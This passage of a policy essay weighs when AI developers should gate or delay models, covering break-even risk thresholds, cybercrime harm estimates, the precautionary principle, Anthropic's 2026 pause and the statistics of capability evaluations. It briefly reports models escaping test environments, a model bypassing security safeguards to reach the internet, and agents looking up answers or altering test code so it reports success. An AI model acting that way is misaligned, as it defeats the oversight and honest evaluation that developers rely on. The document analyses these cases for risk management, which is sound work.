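This assumes the harm would be spread evenly over the year. If more than about a sixth of it came in the first month, waiting would be better for the hosted model too. Biological attacks may well be like this, since withdrawing a model doesn't remove a pathogen somebody has already made with its help.

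Waiting makes less sense when the better test is as slow as a large laboratory trial in biology.

### Deriving thresholds from expected harm

The same reasoning can help a developer decide where to set a capability threshold. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung describe three steps. The developer first sets a limit on acceptable risk. It then builds risk models that trace the paths from a capability to harm, starting with a few key scenarios because it cannot model every scenario. Finally, it looks for the level of capability at which the estimated risk would exceed the limit.

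Suppose the limit is an extra 1-in-10,000 chance per year of a certain kind of attack succeeding. Ten groups attempt the attack each year, and each has a 1-in-100,000 chance of success. If they all use a model that doubles their chances, the yearly risk rises by 10 × 1/100,000, or 1 in 10,000. The capability threshold would then be the ability to double an attacker's chance of success. If only half of the groups had access to the model, the threshold could be higher.

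The authors found that companies mostly asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm and paid too little attention to how likely the harm was, which can make thresholds too strict. They still want risk estimates to inform thresholds without determining them, because the estimates are unreliable. A company might keep a threshold that seems too lax given the risk estimate if the capability brings large benefits or if the company has good reason to distrust the estimate.

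They also treat the balance between false alarms and misses as a value judgment, and favour more caution when the harm is severe and irreversible. The break-even formula leaves out one form of this caution, because it counts a single loss of 20 billion dollars the same as a hundred losses of 200 million. Dutch nuclear regulators are stricter about large accidents, and require an accident that kills ten times as many people to be a hundred times less likely. A developer that shares this view can give the largest disasters extra weight in L, which lowers the break-even.

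Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, try to quantify the expected harm from hacking. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts per year by the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divide this among ten types of attack and estimate what a model like Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, would add to each.

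For ransomware attacks and network takeovers at large companies, the calculation assumes 50,000 attempts a year and $4 million of damage per success. It also assumes that AI adds 10 percent more attempts and that 60 percent of those succeed. The added damage is therefore 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million, or $12 billion a year. The 60 percent comes from a test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a company network in six of ten tries.

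The totals depend heavily on who can use the model:

| Form of release | Added harm per year (billion dollars) |
|---|---|
| Published weights | 135.8 |
| General access through the company's servers | 67.9 |
| General access with safety filters | 39.3 |
| Approved users only | 0.32 |
| Internal use only | Under 0.01 |

Anterola and colleagues use a benchmark of $1 billion in damage, the threshold for a catastrophic incident under California's SB 53. To stay below it, a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5 percent of its level under general access.

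This benchmark is an awkward fit, as the paper acknowledges. The law's figure applies to one incident, while most of the $67.9 billion comes from huge numbers of small crimes such as phishing. More seriously, the same calculation gives about $49.9 billion for a model that never completes the simulated attack. A model would be far over the limit before it showed any of the ability the test measures, so the dollar figures are no help in setting the threshold. Anterola and colleagues instead base their proposed threshold, a rate of complete simulated attacks clearly above zero, on the fact that no model before 2026 had completed one.

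Their figures are more useful for estimating rL. If other models already help with phishing and simple malware, gating this one would prevent only the roughly 18 billion that comes from attacks on large companies. At a cost of 200 million, the break-even would then be about 1.1 percent. If gating prevented nearly all of the 67.9 billion, the break-even would be 0.3 percent.

Much of the calculation still rests on guesses. Whether gated access is good enough depends on the figure for approved users, which in turn depends on how often impostors pass identity checks, how often users evade monitoring or get around the model's refusals, how often criminals hijack accounts, and how well the company protects the weights. Nobody has supplied audited numbers for these. The split among the ten types of attack is also a guess, adjusted to add up to 500 billion. Even the 60 percent success rate is in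 doubt, because multiplying the estimates for each stage of an attack gives 8.4 percent.

Anterola and colleagues don't offer a number for biological weapons. Sophisticated attacks are so rare that researchers can't observe how often people try, how often they succeed or how many would die. The most important missing input is an expert estimate of how much AI helps at the hardest stages, which are obtaining the materials, preparing the agent and delivering it. There is also no biology test that covers the whole path to an attack, is still hard enough for current models and has support across companies.

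### What a delay costs defenders and patients

C is easy to count too narrowly. Lost sales are its most visible part, but some of them are no loss to society because the customers switch to an equally good rival. The larger loss to society may fall on people who would have used the model to fix software or treat disease.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* sets the benefit to defenders at zero in its calculation for hacking. The authors recognise that this overstates the net harm. If defensive AI prevented three-quarters of the damage from phishing and other low-skill attacks, the total harm from general access would fall from $67.9 billion to $30.7 billion.

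In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) model the contest between attackers and defenders. A defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it, which takes nine weeks in their model. An attacker only has to find the flaw and exploit it, or work backwards from the published patch. Giving both sides a better AI model at the same time speeds up both, but the attacker keeps the advantage of having fewer steps. As the shared AI model improves from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, attacks become more frequent and the defender ends up only slightly better off. Withholding the AI model from everyone gives defenders no lead either, so they do best if they get it first.

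For two flaws and a model like Mythos Preview, the best head start was 24 weeks. It prevented about as much damage as three and a half weeks of attacks on an unprotected flaw. The idea has some practical support, since Mozilla used early access to Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser. But the 24-week figure shouldn't be taken as advice. With one flaw instead of two, the best head start was around 12 weeks. Landolt and colleagues also had no measured cost of delay, so they chose one from the range where a limited head start comes out best in their model. To estimate each side's abilities, they used a panel of simulated experts, all run on GPT-5.1.

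Restrictions can also fail to delay the people they are aimed at. A foreign intelligence agency may steal the weights or use another country's model, while a volunteer who maintains free software has to wait. In Commey's baseline, a sophisticated attacker takes an average of about 1.05 years to find an adequate substitute, and an ordinary defender takes 1.43. A year after the restriction begins, the attacker has a 39 percent chance of still lacking one, and the defender has a 50 percent chance. If the model is equally useful to both, releasing it then adds more to the defender's expected ability. But opportunistic criminals would probably not have found a substitute, so they gain nearly the full benefit of a release. Depending on the assumptions, any of Commey's four policies can be best, from gated access to publishing the weights with few restrictions.

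Both problems raise the break-even, because losses to defenders increase C and attackers' substitutes reduce r. If C doubled to 400 million dollars and r fell to 40 percent, the break-even would be 4 percent, and the alarm at 2.2 percent would no longer justify gated access. Admitting more defenders would offset part of the increase in C.

The harm to patients could be much larger. Suppose a model would help researchers develop a treatment that saves 12,000 lives a year. If delaying the model by a month delayed the treatment by a month, 1,000 more people would die. At 10 million dollars a life, those deaths would represent a cost of 10 billion dollars, fifty times the C in the example.

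That is probably far too high for a typical delay. Laboratory work and clinical trials take years, a month saved at the start can be lost later, and gated access can still include the researchers. If the delay had a 1 percent chance of reaching patients in full, the expected cost would be 100 million dollars, which would still raise the break-even from 1 to 1.5 percent. A company's revenue would not reflect any of this cost, and *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* warns that revenue may miss benefits such as fundamental scientific advances.

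### Evaluators and executives

The people who test a model usually don't decide whether to release it. Philosophers of science have debated since the 1950s whether people in the testers' position should consider the harm their errors could cause.

Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists can't avoid making value judgments. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so scientists have to decide when the evidence is strong enough to accept or reject it, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. We demand more confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner's reasoning is now known as the argument from inductive risk.

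In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Richard Jeffrey (1956) replied that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses and leave it to others to act on them. His example was the hypothesis that a batch of polio vaccine contains no live virus. The evidence might be good enough to vaccinate pet monkeys but not children, and the hypothesis doesn't specify who will get the vaccine. A scientist who simply "accepts" it has decided that the evidence is good enough, even though that depends on how the vaccine will be used.

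Jeffrey's point applies well to AI evaluations. In the example, a 2.2 percent probability is high enough to justify gated access but far too low to justify withholding the model. An evaluator who reports only that the model is "below the threshold" has made both decisions, perhaps without knowing the consequences of either. It would be better to report the probability along with the likelihood ratio of 4.5, so that an executive who starts from a different prior can calculate their own probability.

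Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that saying the probability is 2.2 percent is itself accepting a hypothesis about the probability. His argument seems hasty, since an evaluator can give a range and explain what would change it.

A better objection is that evaluators' choices affect the balance between false alarms and misses before they have any probability to report. Heather Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, recounts how philosophers tried to justify theories by reason and evidence alone, and why they could not exclude values completely even there. In a 2000 article on inductive risk, Douglas applied the argument to choices made earlier in research, such as how to classify a borderline tissue sample in a toxicity study. AI evaluators often face similar choices. They have to decide whether a break-in counts as a success if the model was given a hint, and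 when to stop looking for better prompts. A stricter rule for counting successes means fewer false alarms and more misses.

The form of the report also matters. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, the philosopher Katie Steele agrees with critics that Rudner's original argument was flawed, but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers, partly because of how they have to communicate their results. For example, an evaluator whose company recognises only "High" and "not High" has to turn 2.2 percent into one or the other.

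Evaluators can leave most, but not all, of the weighing to executives. They can report the result with and without the hinted success, and say how much effort they put into the search. Executives can write down C, r and L before the results arrive, so that evaluators know the break-even point. Otherwise, evaluators have to guess how worried they should be before raising an alarm, and their guess becomes the company's standard of proof.

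This division of labour works only if the evaluators can justify the probability they report. Jeffrey noted that the most influential statisticians of his day thought this was impossible in many cases, and evaluating a model with new abilities may well be one of those cases.

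## Precaution when no probability can be defended

Suppose two respected experts read the same test results. One puts the chance that the model is dangerous at 0.01 percent and the other at 10 percent. If the break-even probability is 1 percent, as in the example of gated access for a year, the first expert would release the model and the second would restrict it. Averaging their figures doesn't settle the matter, because the answer depends on the averaging method. The ordinary average is about 5 percent, which favours restriction. The geometric average, an alternative for estimates this far apart, is about 0.3 percent, which favours release.

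Another test would help only if it were very strong. An alarm with a likelihood ratio of 4.5 would move the first expert to 0.045 percent and the second to 33 percent, and they would still disagree. The first expert wouldn't reach 1 percent without a result about 100 times as likely from a dangerous model as from a safe one. (These figures are invented.)

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) concludes that cost-benefit analysis is poorly suited to safety-critical decisions when uncertainty is this high. It describes an alternative from climate and disaster planning called robust decision-making, in which planners test each option against many possible futures using several measures of success. Almost no one has tried this on frontier AI.

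The precautionary principle is a much better-known answer. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* traces its appeal to past failures of regulation. With asbestos, for example, regulators waited for proof of a link to lung disease, and by then it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

### Three versions of the principle

The mildest version is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). When serious or irreversible damage threatens, governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it. This rules out one argument without saying who should win the debate. A company whose model has found unknown flaws in two of five targets couldn't refuse to add safeguards merely because two successes prove little. It could still argue that the safeguards cost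 too much. (The declaration is about states and the environment. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) takes up whether precaution in international law also applies to an existential threat from AI.)

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein considers this version trivial because everyone already accepts it. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that industries and regulators have often cited the lack of proof as a reason to do nothing.

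The *Wingspread Statement*, written by about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists at a conference in 1998, is a stronger version of the precautionary principle. It places the burden of proof on the proponent of an activity and requires considering every alternative, including not going ahead. For AI models, this amounts to a rule-out standard. The proponent has to show that the model is safe to some agreed level, which needn't be certainty. This gives companies a reason to investigate the safety of their products, whereas letting them sell until somebody proves harm gives them a reason to avoid investigating.

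In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a version that works as a decision rule. It starts from maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin needs no probabilities, but by itself it is far too cautious. Suppose one option is worth 7 or 6, depending on events, and another is worth 15 or 5. Someone following maximin would choose the first, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1, even if the gain were 99 percent likely. Gardiner defended maximin only under four conditions. He took three from the philosopher John Rawls and added a fourth, that the bad outcome must be realistic.

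The table applies them to two restrictions on the same model.

| Condition | Filter on help with biological weapons | No outside release for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can estimate the probabilities reliably | Holds | Holds |
| Decision-makers care little about gains above the guaranteed minimum | Holds, since few people need the blocked answers | Fails if the model would help patients or defenders |
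| The rejected option could end unacceptably | Holds, since it could end in an epidemic | Holds, but the delay might end unacceptably too |
| The bad outcome is realistic | Depends on the evidence | Depends on the evidence |

The second condition matters most, and whether it holds depends on who is deciding. A company's investors may care a great deal about a year's sales, while the public may lose little if a rival sells a similar product. The economist Jonathan Aldred takes the condition to mean that some outcomes are too bad for any gain to outweigh. That may be true of a pandemic, but delaying a medical treatment by a year also causes deaths, and it is hard to see why only the pandemic deaths should count.

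Gardiner's rule does better than treating all outcomes as equally likely when their probabilities are unknown. With two outcomes, "safe" and "dangerous", that assumption would give every new model a 50 percent chance of being dangerous. In the earlier example, withholding a model for a year became better than gated access once the chance of danger reached 45 percent, so the company would have to withhold every model it built. If it then listed biology, hacking and AI research as separate dangers, "safe" would be one of four outcomes, and the chance of danger would rise to 75 percent without any new evidence.

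*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons for focusing on the worst case. One is that without sharp probabilities we should decide as if they were unfavourable. The other is that bad scenarios deserve extra weight even when we have sharp probabilities. A developer that holds the first view should become less cautious as good data arrive, but one that holds the second may stay cautious even with excellent data. Companies seldom say which view they hold, so it is hard to tell what evidence would persuade them to lift a restriction.

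A company can take precautions without believing that its model is dangerous. Some philosophers have proposed giving evidence of harm more weight than evidence of safety, but critics reply that this would distort people's beliefs over time. A precautionary default avoids this problem because people can act on an assumption for now without having to believe it. Anthropic's former rule that it would act as though a model had crossed a threshold was such a default. Under that rule, evaluators could report their honest estimate while executives assumed the worse case.

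### Delay has risks too

Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objected that strong precaution is "literally paralyzing". Inaction, strict regulation and everything in between all create some risk to health or the environment, so strong precaution forbids them all. The Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* describes the version he objects to as one that reverses the burden of proof and isn't limited to serious or irreversible damage.

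A rule against anything that might lead to a disastrous attack would forbid a company from releasing a model that finds unknown flaws in common software, but also from withholding it or giving approved defenders early access. If the company releases the model to everyone, criminals might use it to shut down hospitals. If the company withholds it, the flaws stay unpatched, and criminals might find them with another model. If it gives defenders early access, an impostor might get in.

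The philosopher Daniel Steel replies that the harm, the evidence and the remedy have to be in proportion. He divides this into two requirements, consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that a version of the precautionary principle must not forbid the precaution it recommends. Efficiency means choosing the least burdensome precaution that meets the first requirement. To find a usable version, Steel sets a safety target, then looks for the weakest standard of evidence that makes the principle's recommendations consistent.

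For the hacking model, the target might be that no attack closes a region's hospitals for a week. Requiring only that somebody can imagine such an attack is too weak, because it rules out every option. Suppose the principle instead requires that somebody has demonstrated the main steps of the attack in realistic tests. It then rules out general release if the model has broken into well-defended networks in such tests. It rules out withholding only if attackers can already get another model that does the same. If they can't, the principle forbids general release but permits both withholding and early access for defenders. Efficiency favours early access, provided that nobody has demonstrated a way for attackers to get in through the approved accounts. In a simulation by Landolt and colleagues, defenders did best when they got the new model first, which supports the same ranking.

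The recommendation from Steel's method can change within months. Once a rival publishes the weights of an equally capable model, attackers have a demonstrated way to cause the same disaster, and a company that withholds its own model mainly hurts defenders. A company can also bias the result through its choice of target. If the target were "no attack using our model", withholding would always pass, even if attackers used other companies' models against many hospitals.

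The method also gives no answer when the evidence against releasing a model is as good as the evidence against withholding it and no third option exists. Sunstein's objection still holds in that case, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that the case is uncommon, citing regulatory histories in which the harms of acting and of not acting were seldom equal. Those histories are mostly about chemicals, pollution and similar hazards, where using less of something rarely caused a disaster. For AI that strengthens defences, the harms of restricting and of not restricting may well be closer to equal.

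Martin Peterson argued in 2006 that no serious version of the precautionary principle is compatible with reasonable conditions on rational choice. Defenders answered that his proof assumed a full list of outcomes and some idea of their relative likelihood, which people lack when they turn to precaution. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* extends his results to cases without those likelihoods, and to cases where people can't compare the values at stake, so that answer no longer works. The results seem most damaging to precaution as a formula for ranking every option. *There is no core to precaution* also rejects such formulas, arguing that a few ordinary practices in navigation match our intuitions about precaution better than Gardiner's rule does. A burden of proof or a default assumption is closer to those practices than a formula is.

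### How much evidence should trigger precaution

If every imaginable disaster justified a restriction, no company could release anything. But requiring a minimum probability doesn't help when no probability can be defended. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) identifies the same problem in the debate over whether to protect AI systems that might be sentient. A rule that requires protection above a set probability of sentience gives no usable answer if nobody can say with confidence whether a system exceeds it.

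The philosopher David Resnik uses plausibility instead of probability. He considers a threat plausible if there are scientific arguments for it, such as a close precedent or a good fit with existing knowledge. He keeps this separate from probability, so a threat can be plausible even if we think it almost certainly won't happen. The economist Alan Randall argues that stronger evidence of a graver threat justifies a stronger remedy. He would also accept weaker evidence of a threat when the remedy is likely to produce more evidence. By that reasoning, a trial with a few approved users should require less evidence than cancelling a launch, since the trial also shows what the model can do.

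For AI models, a sensible minimum would be that a specialist can describe a route to serious harm step by step, and that somebody has observed this model, or a similar one, completing a step that used to stop most attackers. A model that found unknown flaws in two well-defended systems would meet this minimum, even if it had a hint for one of them, but the idea that a chatbot might invent a weapon nobody has thought of would not.

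This minimum would miss dangers that nobody can describe, which some people consider the main reason for precaution. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) works out when that reasoning succeeds. It compares a well-understood option with one whose results depend partly on "unknown unknowns", and groups everything nobody has described into a single leftover state of the world. In one version of the calculation, the well-understood option wins if its smallest possible advantage in the leftover state, weighted by how much that state counts, is larger than the other option's advantage in the described states. The argument for precaution therefore requires assuming a minimum for how bad the surprises will be. Ignorance alone doesn't justify that assumption, because surprises can also be good. The assumption is easier to defend for published weights, where the developer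 can't respond to a bad surprise, than for a model on the developer's own servers.

The European Commission's *Communication on the Precautionary Principle* (2000) turns these ideas into a procedure for regulators. The procedure starts with a scientific evaluation that is as complete as possible and states the uncertainty at each stage. Regulators may invoke the principle only if the evaluation identifies a possible danger but can't determine the risk with enough certainty. Their measures should be proportionate to the level of protection they want, consistent with measures in similar cases, and based on the likely benefits and drawbacks of both acting and not acting. Regulators must review these provisional measures as new data arrive, and may require the producer to supply the missing evidence.

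*Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* cites the Commission's communication as an example of loose, qualitative talk about precaution. The communication is loose, because two regulators could follow every step and still disagree about whether a ban was proportionate. But its steps do rule out restrictions based on a merely conceivable danger, since the evaluation has to identify a danger first. The review is the weakest part, because the Commission ties the end of a measure to scientific progress and sets no fixed date, so a restriction could last for years if nobody did the research.

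### The record of regulatory false alarms

Past cases suggest that precaution does not regularly lead to pointless restrictions. In *The Precautionary Principle and False Alarms* (2013), a chapter of a European Environment Agency report, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner reviewed 88 cases that other writers had described as false alarms. They checked whether regulators had acted against something that later proved harmless, and found only four such cases: the 1976 swine flu vaccination campaign in the United States, saccharin, food irradiation and Southern corn leaf blight, a maize disease. In most of the others, the risk was real, scientists were still arguing about it, or nobody had regulated it.

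The sweetener saccharin is an example of a false alarm. It caused bladder cancer in rats, so the United States required warning labels, but researchers later found that the mechanism in rats didn't apply to people. The alarm was reasonable given the early evidence, and the labels were a fairly inexpensive response.

However, four out of 88 is not the rate at which precaution goes wrong, because Hansen and Tickner started from published accusations. Their result mainly measures how reliable the accusers were. A product that a company quietly abandoned, or a drug that reached patients two years late, was much less likely to be in the sample. Their criteria also favour a low count, because they didn't count a case as a false alarm while scientists still disagreed about it, and a ban can prolong a disagreement by removing the exposure that researchers would study. A public scare can also do damage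 even if no regulation follows.

Even if the rate were that low, it wouldn't show that regulators had struck a good balance, since they might have had so few false alarms because they waited too long to act. The study is good evidence against the claim that precaution has a long record of absurd mistakes, but it is little help in estimating how often AI companies should expect to be wrong.

### Waiting for evidence about AI

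The *International AI Safety Report*, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls the policymakers' version of this problem the "evidence dilemma". Its second edition, from February 2026, explains that AI abilities advance quickly while evidence about their risks arrives slowly. Governments may lock in measures that don't work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait.

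In *Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argue that policy should follow credible evidence and also help to produce it. Their proposals include encouraging companies to test models before release, requiring them to disclose more about safety, and protecting outside researchers who look for problems. These measures are easy to defend on thin evidence because they are useful whether the danger turns out to be large or small.

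*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, 2025) warns that requiring strong evidence before regulating can keep that evidence from being gathered. AI companies control much of the information about their own models. If a government won't require disclosure until somebody proves harm, outsiders may never get the information they need to prove it. The paper compares this with the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which used calls for more research to delay regulation. It also points out that harms are easier to study when they have happened before and are easy to measure.

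Both papers want governments to adopt rules that produce evidence, but they differ more in what they warn against. Casper and colleagues are right that finding no evidence of danger tells us little if nobody was able to look, because an untested model is almost as likely to have a clean record if it is dangerous as if it is safe. Their argument justifies mandatory testing and disclosure, which cost little and would reveal whether the worry was sound. But a long ban needs some evidence of its own, since otherwise missing evidence would count in favour of any restriction anybody proposed.

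### Anthropic's delay of November 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay of 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), described steps the company had taken to slow down. News reports disagreed about what it had delayed. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) described a delay in training, and Eadicicco described a pause in general release. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported a six-week delay in the release. Passages from the essay quoted by Johnson and in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) show that there were three separate delays.

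| What Anthropic delayed | For how long | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining (the first main stage of training) of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | To improve alignment and the security of the weights |
| General release of new frontier models | Until its misuse classifiers improve | The classifiers were below the standard that more capable models require |
| Full internal use of one frontier model | While testing continued | To strengthen monitoring and controls |

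Anthropic delayed both training and release, but the six weeks apply only to training. The release pause had started before the essay made it public.

Amodei was referring to the training delay when he said nothing had gone wrong. He wrote that the delay was not due to any incident or to "a credible concern that such an incident had occurred". This does not rule out credible concern about what the next model might do. The release pause did follow a specific finding, but that finding concerned the safeguards, not a model's abilities.

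The training delay is the harder case because nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet, but there was relevant evidence from similar systems. Johnson reported that models from several companies, including Anthropic, had escaped their test environments over the summer. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access. This evidence is enough to make the threat plausible in Resnik's sense. Requiring Anthropic to have an incident of its own first would repeat the mistake regulators made with asbestos.

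It is less clear how far the delay set Anthropic back or what it achieved. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors seemed untroubled. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway.

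In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, estimated that the training delay would set back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because research continues in the meantime. He thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Anthropic also plans to try a 14-day wait before using each new frontier model to help improve its successors. If the company kept the wait in place as AI took over more of the research, Lifland expects that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

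The estimate of two to three days is a strong argument against treating the delay as a way to slow AI down. But Anthropic's main stated purpose was to secure the weights and improve alignment before training a more capable model, and six weeks of that work could be useful even if the delay hardly changed the date of the next breakthrough. Nolan reported that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. This makes it less likely that the delay was only for show. Amodei said the delay could run past January if progress was unsatisfactory, but the paragraph announcing it doesn't define the "higher standard" required. Without a definition, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic will resume because it has met the standard or because it no longer wants to wait.

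Amodei asks for much more evidence before a full stop. He considers pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, and writes that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. Lifland would reverse the burden of proof. He wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments seek an international agreement, and to avoid building AI that could threaten human existence until they know with high confidence how to do it safely. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing the race. Both are trying to avoid a catastrophe, so using maximin to choose between their positions requires deciding which worst case is worse and whether a pause would make China more or less likely to race.

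## Why early test results mislead

Suppose a developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards once a model can solve half of the hacking tasks of a certain kind, and in the first week of testing a model solves 12 out of 20, or 60 percent. Its true success rate may still be below half if it was lucky with these 20 tasks or found some of the answers online. The true rate may also be much higher than 60 percent if the testers gave the model poor tools or stopped it too early.

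Luck causes random error, which shrinks as the developer adds tasks. Leaked answers and poor tools cause systematic errors, each of which pushes results in one direction and isn't reduced by adding tasks.

### Twelve out of twenty

The developer wants to know the model's true rate, meaning the share of all similar tasks it would solve. The 95 percent Wilson interval, a standard confidence interval for proportions, runs from about 39 to 78 percent. The 50 percent line is well inside that range. A model with a true rate of exactly 50 percent would solve 12 or more of the 20 tasks about a quarter of the time.

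The result may be even less informative than the interval suggests. Suppose dangerous models solve 70 percent of such tasks and safe ones solve 50 percent. (These figures and those in the other worked examples below are invented.) The chance of exactly 12 successes is 11.4 percent for a dangerous model and 12.0 percent for a safe one. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.95, so the result should barely change how worried the developer is.

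With 60 successes in 100 tasks, the interval would run from 50.2 to 69.1 percent, so its lower end would be only just above the line. Few tests of dangerous abilities are that large, since experts have to write and check the tasks. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that the usual formula also gives error bars that are too narrow for small tests. In its simulations, intervals that should have contained the true rate 95 percent of the time did so only 92.5 percent of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer.

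The formula fails worst when a model solves no tasks. If the model fails all 20, the formula gives an interval of zero width, which implies that the model can never succeed. The Wilson interval for the same result goes up to 16 percent. The difference matters for ruling out a capability, because attackers can try repeatedly. A model with a true success rate of 10 percent has about a 12 percent chance of failing all 20 tasks, but an attacker who used it against 20 similar targets would have an 88 percent chance of breaking into at least one.

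### Related tasks and repeated attempts

These calculations treat the 20 tasks as 20 separate pieces of evidence. But if four of them depend on the same trick, a model that knows the trick will probably solve all four, and one that doesn't will probably fail all four. For groups of equal size, statisticians estimate the effective number of tasks as

**n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)**

where n is the number of tasks, m is the number in each group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. With 20 tasks in groups of four and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number is 20 / 2.5, or 8. The interval around 60 percent then widens to roughly 29 to 85 percent.

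The effect can be large in real tests. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) measured it for DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Allowing for the shared passages made the standard error, the usual measure of a score's random error, about three times as large, so the test was about as precise as one with 1,000 unrelated questions. Another benchmark has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, and its 2,500 questions gave about the same precision as 700 unrelated ones. Miller's correction works well for tests of this size, but Bowyer and colleagues found that it gives confidence intervals that are too narrow when the test is small.

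Running the same tasks again is the easiest way to get more data, and it shows how much scores vary because models choose their words partly at random. *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for these statistics, warns that two runs of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. But reruns don't reduce the noise that comes from the choice of tasks. Miller works through a case where difficulty is spread evenly, from questions the model never gets right to ones it always does. Making four attempts at each question instead of one halves the variance (the square of the standard error), but even unlimited attempts would remove only two-thirds of it. After a few runs, a developer learns more from new tasks than from further reruns.

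### Many tests at once

A developer may run dozens of tests on one model. If it runs ten independent tests, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm on a safe model, a safe model will set off at least one alarm about 40 percent of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰). With 30 tests, the figure rises to 79 percent. Real tests overlap, which lowers these figures. If ten tests always agreed, they would give a false alarm only 5 percent of the time.

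The standard remedy for false alarms is to require stronger evidence from each test. If the developer cuts each test's false-alarm rate to 0.5 percent, the chance of any false alarm falls to about 5 percent, but misses become more common. If scores follow a bell curve, a test that caught 80 percent of dangerous models at the old setting would catch only about 46 percent at the new one. The stricter setting is a poor choice when a miss does far more harm than a false alarm. It is usually better to keep the more sensitive setting and repeat any positive test on fresh tasks.

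Testers who try several prompts to draw out a model's best performance can overestimate its ability if they report only the highest score. Suppose they try ten prompts on the same 20 tasks. If the model's true success rate is 50 percent with every prompt, there is a 45 percent chance that at least one prompt will score 70 percent or higher. The testers would think they had found a better prompt. They can avoid this by choosing the prompt on one set of tasks and scoring it on another.

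### Scores that are too high

A model may have seen the answers in its training data, or it may look them up during the test. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) describes an evaluation with Cybench, a set of hacking challenges in which the model must find a hidden string of text. Some agents (models that act through software tools) found write-ups online that contained the strings. In other evaluations, agents exploited bugs in the scoring or changed the test's code so that it always reported success.

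Suppose a model can really solve 40 percent of a set of tasks, and the answers to a quarter of them are online. It will score 55 percent on average. If the developer responds by running 2,000 tasks from the same source, the interval will shrink to about 53 to 57 percent, and the developer will be confident that the model has crossed a 50 percent line it is well below. Reading the logs of what the model did would show the problem after a handful of tasks. (The logs can also show something worse than the score did. A model that finds a flaw in the scoring software has, after all, found a flaw in some software.)

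A test can also be easier than the real task. A hacking challenge usually tells the model that there is a flaw to find, and nobody is watching for intruders. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) points out that a score of 60 percent predicts how the model will do on other questions from the same set, but real targets don't come from that set. It adds that a test can underestimate the danger, because an attacker may find an approach that the test didn't allow for.

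### Scores that are too low

Barnett and Thiergart give an older example of how much elicitation can matter. In one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5 percent of instances of a common software flaw. When other researchers gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71 percent on the first attempt and 100 percent when it could try repeatedly.

Newer measurements show that simply letting a model work for longer has a large effect on its results. Evaluators usually cap the number of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) raised the cap on its hacking tasks from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million. It measured each model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes 80 percent of the time, in hours of a skilled person's work. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the higher cap raised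 the estimated horizon of the best models from roughly 2 hours to 14. One recent model went from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

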